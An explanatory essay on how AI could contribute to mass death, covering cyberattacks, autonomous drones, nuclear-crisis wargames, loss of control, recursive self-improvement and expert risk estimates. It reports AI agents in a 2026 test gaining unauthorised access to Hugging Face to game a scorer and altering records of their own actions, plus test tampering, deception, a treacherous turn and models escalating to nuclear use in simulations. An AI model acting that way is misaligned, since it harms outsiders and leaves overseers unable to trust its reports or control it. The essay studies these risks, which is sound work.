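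A cyberattack would probably have to cut off power or water across a large region for weeks to kill millions. Generators would run out of fuel, and deliveries of food and medicine would break down. An attacker would have to disrupt many utilities at once, even though they often use different equipment, and do damage that engineers could not quickly reverse. Destroyed hardware is the worst case, since replacing a large transformer can take a year or more.

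AI would help attackers most by letting them hit many targets at once. Skilled hackers are scarce, but a model's developer, or a thief who has stolen the model, can run thousands of copies of it with enough computing power. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can attack real systems in groups. It is much less clear that AI makes each outage longer. A forecast of mass death from cyberattacks should therefore give reasons why repairs would fail, which evidence about how well models break into networks can't provide.

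### The defenders' case

Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws they need to repair. According to AISI, defenders have reported that recent models have brought large advances in finding flaws, and OpenAI was reporting the two flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers. One repair protects everyone who installs it. If defenders get each new model first, they could in principle remove most of the flaws it can find before attackers have a comparable model.

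The weak point is installing the patches. McGlave and colleagues note that hospitals often run old software and don't update it often enough. A hospital that takes a year to install a patch gets little from a head start of four to seven months, and publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw is.

Hospitals may also have too little incentive to replace old systems quickly. The draft roughly estimates that an attack costs the average hospital $1.5 million in lost revenue, about 0.66% of its annual revenue. Replacing the systems could easily cost more than that, and most of the harm from not replacing them falls on patients. A developer deciding whether to delay a release has the same flawed incentive, since most of the harm from releasing too early would fall on others.

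The defenders' case is therefore strong for a browser that updates itself on a billion computers, but much weaker for targets that matter more for mass death, such as a water plant with old controllers and one technician.

### Cheap autonomous weapons

Armed forces can also use AI to kill deliberately. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Small drones make such weapons cheap, and onboard software lets a drone continue its attack after the enemy jams its radio link.

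One operator can steer only a few drones, so flying 100,000 by hand takes tens of thousands of trained people. Autonomy removes that limit. As an illustration, 100,000 drones at $1,000 each would cost $100 million, and if one in ten killed one person, 10,000 people would die. Governments can already kill on that scale without AI, but with autonomous weapons they would need far fewer people willing to take part. Mass killing has been held in check partly because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on civilians and officials sometimes leak the plans.

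Speed is another danger. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, has warned about machines acting faster than people can deliberate. If every drone's software contains the same error, they could all make the same mistake before anyone can call them back.

Drones, like bombs, do not spread by themselves. Someone has to build them, bring them within range and get them past the defences, so a government or a large armed group is more likely than an individual to kill many people with them.

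The leading AI developers also have less control over this route than over the others. A drone can recognise a vehicle or a person with a small model that many companies could train, so manufacturers could still build such drones if OpenAI or Anthropic refused to help. The leading developers' larger models matter more for work away from the drone, such as sorting surveillance data into lists of targets. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was partly about autonomous weapons, but a developer that refuses such work may lose the contract to a competitor.

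### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, a toll on the scale of the worst pandemics. AI could contribute to such a war without controlling any weapon. In a crisis, officials might ask a model what an enemy's movements mean and how to respond. If its answer overstates the threat or recommends escalation, a leader with only minutes to decide might act on it.

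Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models behave in such a crisis by having them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair and one for each model against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

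In 95% of games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning alerts, posturing or demonstrations. Payne did not count this as use. He set the threshold for use at the actual employment of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller type intended for the battlefield. The shares of each model's games that reached this threshold and the two above it were:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
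|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate actual use. Payne ranked threatening strategic strikes above carrying out a tactical strike, so a model that went straight to the threat would apparently count as having crossed the threshold for a tactical strike, even if it fired nothing.

The last column represents only three cases of all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose it once, by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. This rule turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, into all-out war.

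GPT-5.2 reached the threshold for tactical use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

There are good reasons not to read these percentages as a forecast. The models played heads of state, whereas a real government would more likely use a model as one adviser among many. The game also had to have a winner, and destruction in it had no real consequences for the models. Their behaviour might change with a different prompt or a newer model, and 21 games is a small sample. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. He also argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers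 calibrate them against how people reason.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whose work Payne summarises, put language models and national security experts through the same simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. That makes it harder to dismiss Payne's results as a product of his rules. The two studies support the fairly modest claim that a government should not assume a model's advice will be cautious, especially when time is short.

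In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either joint statement, and neither statement is a binding treaty.

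The American wording is stricter because "informing" covers the advice as well as the order to launch. But a human in the loop may not have time to check a model's analysis of thousands of sensor readings and intercepted messages. Governments may also see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because the automation reduced human control. A government that wants an enemy to believe its threats would then have a reason to weaken its promise of human control when that promise matters most.

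## AI agents acting outside human control

Unlike a biological attack or bad advice in a nuclear crisis, loss of control over AI could cause mass deaths without anyone wanting to kill or any official following bad advice. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had this danger in mind when he wrote that AI could kill all humans. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that arises when AI systems build their own successors.

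The argument that loss of control could cause mass death has five premises:

1. Training rewards outcomes that only approximate what people want.
2. Capable agents find harmful ways to reach those outcomes.
3. The agents gain the means to act on a large scale.
4. People cannot stop them in time.
5. What the agents then do kills a great many people.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. But the premises are not independent, because a more capable agent would be better at finding harmful shortcuts, getting into other people's computers and avoiding shutdown.

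### Rewards that only approximate the goal

Developers train agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score never fully captures what the developer wants. If a programming task is scored by a set of tests, a model can score well by writing good code or by tampering with the tests. Grey and Segerie use the term specification gaming for behaviour that technically satisfies the instructions but defeats their purpose.

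URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. It also says that about 25 of the 44 incidents of misbehaviour METR analysed involved deception. Because that share covers only cases of misbehaviour, it doesn't show how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

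Cheating on a programming test does not show that a model would hurt anyone. Developers also train models to refuse harmful actions, so a model could learn to cheat on tests and still refuse to hurt people. The argument that such cheating could lead to mass loss of life depends on agents continuing to take shortcuts even when the shortcuts injure people.

Grey and Segerie describe a worse possibility, the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well during training and pursues different priorities once it is capable enough. This hypothesis is hard to refute by testing, because an aligned model and a deceptive one would both behave well while people were watching. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

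### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence that agents will harm outsiders comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

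The agents apparently wanted a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They were trying to get past a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. Agents joined in even after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task, so they had not simply misunderstood the rules. At least one agent declined to take part and called the activity malicious in its written reasoning.

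The agents also coordinated with each other. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group. METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated had been slightly altered by the agents whose actions they described.

METR's investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. They acknowledge that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. A developer that hides an incident avoids such a report, so developers have little incentive to be open unless someone requires it.

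Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. It disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That rate depends on the tasks and the safeguards, so it is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

These incidents show that agents can do unauthorised harm to people outside the company that runs them, and that hundreds of agents can coordinate without anyone having planned it. Nobody died, and investigators did not show that any agent had a lasting hostile goal.

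The agents' lack of a hostile goal is only limited reassurance, because the argument that AI could cause mass loss of life doesn't require one. Hundreds of agents attacked a company over a test score, and nobody knows whether they would have done the same if the attack had endangered lives. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask this kind of question after an incident, including whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The developer might be able to fix the cause if training did reinforce it, but would otherwise have a harder problem.

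Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The attack was unusually easy to understand because the agents left tens of thousands of readable messages, and more capable agents might leave fewer.

### The means to kill, and the time to stop it

An agent needs more than access to one company's files to kill on a large scale. It faces the same obstacles as a human attacker. An outage has to last longer than the backup systems, and a biological weapon takes laboratory work. An agent cannot do that work itself, so it would also have to pay or deceive people to do it.

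An agent that runs on its developer's computers is also vulnerable because the developer can turn them off. According to METR, the July attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that more capable systems might keep operating outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are difficult to contain. Such a network would need a steady supply of powerful chips that nobody noticed or managed to cut off. That requirement is hard to meet for today's largest models, but it gets easier as developers find ways to run equally capable models on less hardware.

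Turning a system off also requires someone to notice in time. The agents' message board was active for more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and evidently nobody at OpenAI shut it down. The delay was survivable because the agents were seeking a test score and the models' capabilities changed little from week to week. If models improved much faster, the same delay could matter far more.

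### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. A prominent September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues argues that this process could accelerate out of control. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

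In the proposed feedback loop, AI systems do more of the research, which enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems that can do still more. Leading developers employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's existing computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if AI matched human experts at research and cost about as much to run as it does now.

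Adding researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Economists use a number, r, the returns to research effort, to represent the balance between added effort and the growing difficulty of new discoveries. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

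In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of the AI workforce takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That ratio is about 89% when r is 1.2 and 72% when r is 1.9. If r is 1.9 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes just over four months and the third about three. The infinite series of doublings then takes less than two years in total, so the workforce in the model becomes infinite within that time.

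No real process can grow to infinity in a finite time, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains part of the reason. Each trip round the loop in which AI improves AI would have to get rapidly shorter, approaching zero, but training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Ord doesn't conclude that the loop is harmless. He describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which could still be too fast for a regulator or a safety team to respond.

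Chan and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles. Research needs computing power for experiments, and nobody knows whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Training data could run short, especially in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate and hold up the rest.

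Recursive self-improvement would make loss of control more dangerous mainly by giving people less time to correct mistakes. Developers can now find a fault in one model over months of use and correct it in the next. If development were ten times faster, several generations of models could arrive before anyone understood the fault in the first. People who no longer did the research would also lose the practice they need to recognise faults. A misaligned model could pass its flaws to its successors by corrupting their training. AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues note, but that helps only if people can trust the systems doing it.

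### How far the loop has gone

No public evidence shows a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that the gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

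On 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

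Anthropic's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI assistance speeds up progress by making human researchers faster, but a self-sustaining loop of AI development would continue without them.

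Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's overall progress only doubled. METR treated the 12-fold estimate as very weak evidence because it came from informal polls. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the extra work is not producing better models, and something other than labour must be limiting progress.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations. The true increase could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish said this evidence was commercially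 sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public has to take the most important conclusion about the pace of AI partly on trust.

There is some reason not to accept developers' safety claims on trust alone. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim, though it could still have been true.

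After the November findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of the acceleration implied by METR's figures below 4%. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, and their forecast is also subject to all the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months on the current path.

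### The case for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case that loss of control would kill everyone, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and can't read a system's goals from the numbers that training produces. Training for an outcome therefore yields preferences related to that outcome but not identical to it. For example, evolution shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, but humans invented calorie-free sweeteners.

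Even without hating anyone, a superintelligence with slightly wrong preferences would have uses for the energy and materials that people depend on. It would also have a reason to remove people, because they might switch it off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose a conflict with it because it would be better at planning, research and persuasion.

The case in *If Anyone Builds It* relies heavily on the claim that developers get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody could learn from one that killed everyone. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, says that people have built bridges thousands of times but have never aligned a superintelligence, and that the heads of AI companies don't have even a mildly detailed plan for doing so.

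One reply is that developers have had many tries with weaker systems. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was a failure of control that people survived and studied. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a method tested on systems too weak to take over may fail on the first one strong enough. The main disagreement is probably about whether dangerous behaviour appears gradually and looks much the same in stronger models. If it does, developers can learn from small failures, but they can't if it appears only when a system is capable of taking over.

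The final step, from losing control to everyone's death, has the least evidence. A superintelligence might find it easier to leave people alive, and nobody can test a claim about a system that doesn't exist. But mass death on a smaller scale requires much weaker assumptions. Agents no more capable than the best human hackers could kill thousands if they disabled hospitals or power across a large region while pursuing an unrelated task.

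Extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else, so even a purely selfish executive should want to avoid it. In explaining why developers take the risk anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that each engineer may think their own choice makes little difference, but they put more weight on people's tendency to get used to enormous risks, fall in love with hopeful ideas and say that the world may end without quite believing it. If this is right, fear of death restrains developers only to the extent that they really expect to die.

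### The sceptics' replies

The best-known replies predate the incidents of 2026, so those incidents are a useful test of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish capability from power, because an AI system can be very capable without controlling anything important, and institutions are slow to hand over control where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a system that ignored the obvious intent behind its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor would protect people with ordinary measures, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, so that safety doesn't depend on the model having good goals.

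The July attack supports part of this view, since ordinary engineering failures, including broken tasks and poor isolation, explain much of what went wrong. But the agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them, which weakens the assurance that AI systems will have only the power people choose to give them. The argument about slow adoption has a similar gap, because developers use their newest models first inside their own companies, where adoption is fast and outsiders see little. Slow adoption still keeps hospitals and armies from trusting AI too early.

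Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of the physical world and can't plan well. He also argues that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate, and that engineers need not give machines the one evolution gave humans. METR's findings are limited evidence against the idea that language models will soon stop improving, because the index covers easily checked tasks, at which such models do best. His point about domination is sound but limited, since the agents that attacked a company in July showed no wish to dominate anyone.

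Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable, especially in situations unlike their training data, and that making them larger will not fix this. An unreliable system is unlikely to carry out a takeover that requires thousands of steps to go right, but it could easily cause an accident. Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so his doubts about AI's abilities have not led him to regard it as safe.

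## How large the risk is, and how much risk people accept

Most AI researchers are much less sure of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, but they don't rule it out. Katja Grace, who leads surveys for the research group AI Impacts, has asked thousands of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable, and the median answer has been 5% or 10%. Whether developers are taking too much risk depends on how reliable these estimates are and how much risk people would accept for AI's potential benefits.

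### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace's team ran its latest survey in late 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Among the 1,489 people who answered the extinction question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18%, pulled up by some very high answers, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

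In 2023 the median was 5% for most versions of the question. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind, and researchers did not necessarily become twice as worried in a year. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart had already found in 2023 that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean for the version quoted above as 16.2%, so it rose by only about two points.

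Grace explains in *FAQ* that each respondent in 2023 saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. One asked about AI advances causing the outcome at any time, and another about them causing it within 100 years. The third asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The median answer was 10% for the third version and 5% for the other two. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The third version's median was probably higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

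Wording has had much larger effects on other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years between researchers' median dates for the "full automation of labor" and for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Grace also describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people had to give the probability of extinction as "1 in X" after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual prompt.

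Grace doubts that her respondents wrote 5% to mean a tiny chance, because 0% or 1% would have been the more natural answer. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. This is a good reason to think the answers weren't careless, though they could still be wrong.

The people who answer may also be unusually concerned about AI. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might be biased towards alarm. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. Her evidence makes a large bias unlikely in 2023, but one is more plausible in 2024 because the response rate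 was lower.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of Grace's question was between 40% and 60%.

Grace's figures also don't measure the chance of mass death. A future in which AI systems permanently ruled people who lived in comfort might count as severe disempowerment. Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind, so a median of 10% doesn't mean the typical researcher sees a 10% chance of everyone dying.

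### Figures from inside the companies

Employees and former employees who publicly estimate the risk often mean extinction, and their figures are higher. Hubinger gave his figure the week Jacob Coxon resigned, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his figure and two others, and SMARTmania and Alexander report the remaining two.

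| Person | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | No period reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No period stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, as reported | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | No period reported |

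Chief executives have usually been vaguer. In 2025 Dario Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean anything from dictatorship to extinction. The same year, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance of "annihilation" at about 20%.

Hubinger's and Williams's estimates differ more than they appear to, because they cover different periods. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% chance over three years is about 33% a year, roughly thirty times as high. Part of the gap may be due to Williams's assumption that nobody regulates AI or slows it down.

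The people who give such figures do not represent the companies' staff as a whole. SMARTmania reports that Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees and has released 12, including those with Nanda and Irving. Palisade found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. People who worry about extinction are more likely to join a safety team.

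Marketing is a poor explanation for the fear, though some people suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers they should be suspicious because the company pays her. But Alexander points out that academics with no company to promote are about as worried, and that several people gave up a lot of money to leave the companies and issue warnings. This evidence doesn't show that the percentages are accurate.

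None of these people has a track record on the question. A meteorologist's forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain, but nobody can run that check for extinction. When the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, he called it not unreasonable but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

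In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. She is right that 10% is not a measurement. But a developer that releases a model also relies on an estimate that the risk is low enough, and that estimate is just as hard to test.

Some estimates concern a smaller catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance that, without more safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so most of that 10% could reflect financial losses rather than deaths.

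### A forecast of AI-enabled pandemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts of a narrower event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The forecasts came from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

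*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The experts assessed safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They estimated that safeguards would reduce the annual risk from 1.25% (not 1.5%) to 0.4%. Under these demanding safeguards, developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals), and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Good open-weight models are already public, so the real world does not fully match the scenario with safeguards.

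The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% makes an event that kills at least 100,000 people 1.2 percentage points more likely each year, which adds at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, and in most of them no such event would happen. It is also a minimum, because the worst epidemics kill far more than 100,000 people. If the average death toll were a million, the increase would be 12,000 expected deaths a year.

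*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research group GovAI, considers attacks by a lone terrorist. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also did well in a study of attack planning, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Another version, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% and 12,000 additional deaths. Both increases in probability are smaller than 1.2 points, but the death tolls are higher because the figures imply between one and two million deaths per epidemic. The number of deaths per epidemic therefore affects these estimates more than the disagreement about probability does.

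It is harder to say whether the 1.5% applies now. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The condition for the higher risk, taken literally, has therefore been met. But the experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be very useful in a laboratory, and the 2025 trial of novices gave that assumption little support. The true figure could well be between 0.3% and 1.5%, although more capable models have come out since the trial.

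Safeguards that cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would avoid at least 850 expected deaths a year. GovAI's report values 10,000 deaths at $120 billion, or $12 million each, which makes the safeguards worth at least $10 billion a year. Screening DNA orders would almost certainly cost much less. Keeping the weights of every frontier model private might cost more, since many researchers and companies rely on open models.

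### Nuclear reactors and airliners

Engineers who design reactors and aircraft also have to estimate the chance of very rare disasters, and regulators set limits on that chance. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines, a reactor should have serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000 years. American and European aviation rules require that it be "extremely improbable" for an airliner to have a failure that prevents it from flying and landing safely, which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours.

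Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed a limit that is easier to compare with the AI figures. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. That death toll is close to California's threshold for a catastrophe.

The British limit of one in 5,000 is 0.02%. The 1.2-point rise in the pandemic forecast is 60 times as high, for an event that kills at least 2,000 times as many people. Hubinger's figure of about 1% a year is about 50 times the limit, for a risk to everyone on Earth.

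The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. The British limit applies to one industrial site, whereas the pandemic forecast covers every AI model and every possible attacker. Regulators also weigh a risk against its benefits, and advanced AI could be far more beneficial than one chemical plant. Engineers' calculations can also be wrong. Five large reactors have had core meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American guideline.

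But none of these points comes close to closing a gap of 50 or 60 times, especially when the disaster would be much larger. Aircraft manufacturers, unlike AI developers, must also show a regulator that a design is safe before it can carry passengers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that AI developers should have to show before release that the risk is small, and that they have failed to do so. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own and that more research was needed. Häggström compares this with the atomic bomb project, which also went ahead after physicists concluded that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but recommended further work.

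### What the public says

Officials set the limits for reactors, and ordinary people might accept more risk or less. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Other surveys have found opinion leaning the same way. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He also says that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. The four-in-five figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey, which asked people to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" even if development slows and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.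 Some of the 80% may therefore have chosen the rules mainly to protect their data.

NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cites two polls. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. In a poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation and so has an interest in the result, 65% wanted American companies to pace themselves even if China did not agree to, which means accepting a possible competitive disadvantage.

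These polls show that most Americans want developers to go more slowly. But the pollsters did not ask how much growth or medical progress people would give up for a given reduction in the risk of mass death, so the polls don't show the highest probability people would accept. The popularity of chatbots doesn't show this either, because a person who cancels a subscription loses a useful product and barely changes the risk. Hundreds of millions of people could use AI and still want its developers to slow down.

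### Consent

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who suggests jumping a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and the passenger's family. Almost anyone would refuse. The driver asks the passenger first, but Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be putting at risk.

The medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply to a whole society. Giving every person a veto would let one objector block any large project, including vaccines and power stations, while majority rule would expose the minority to a risk they had refused. Häggström therefore asks for collective instead of individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

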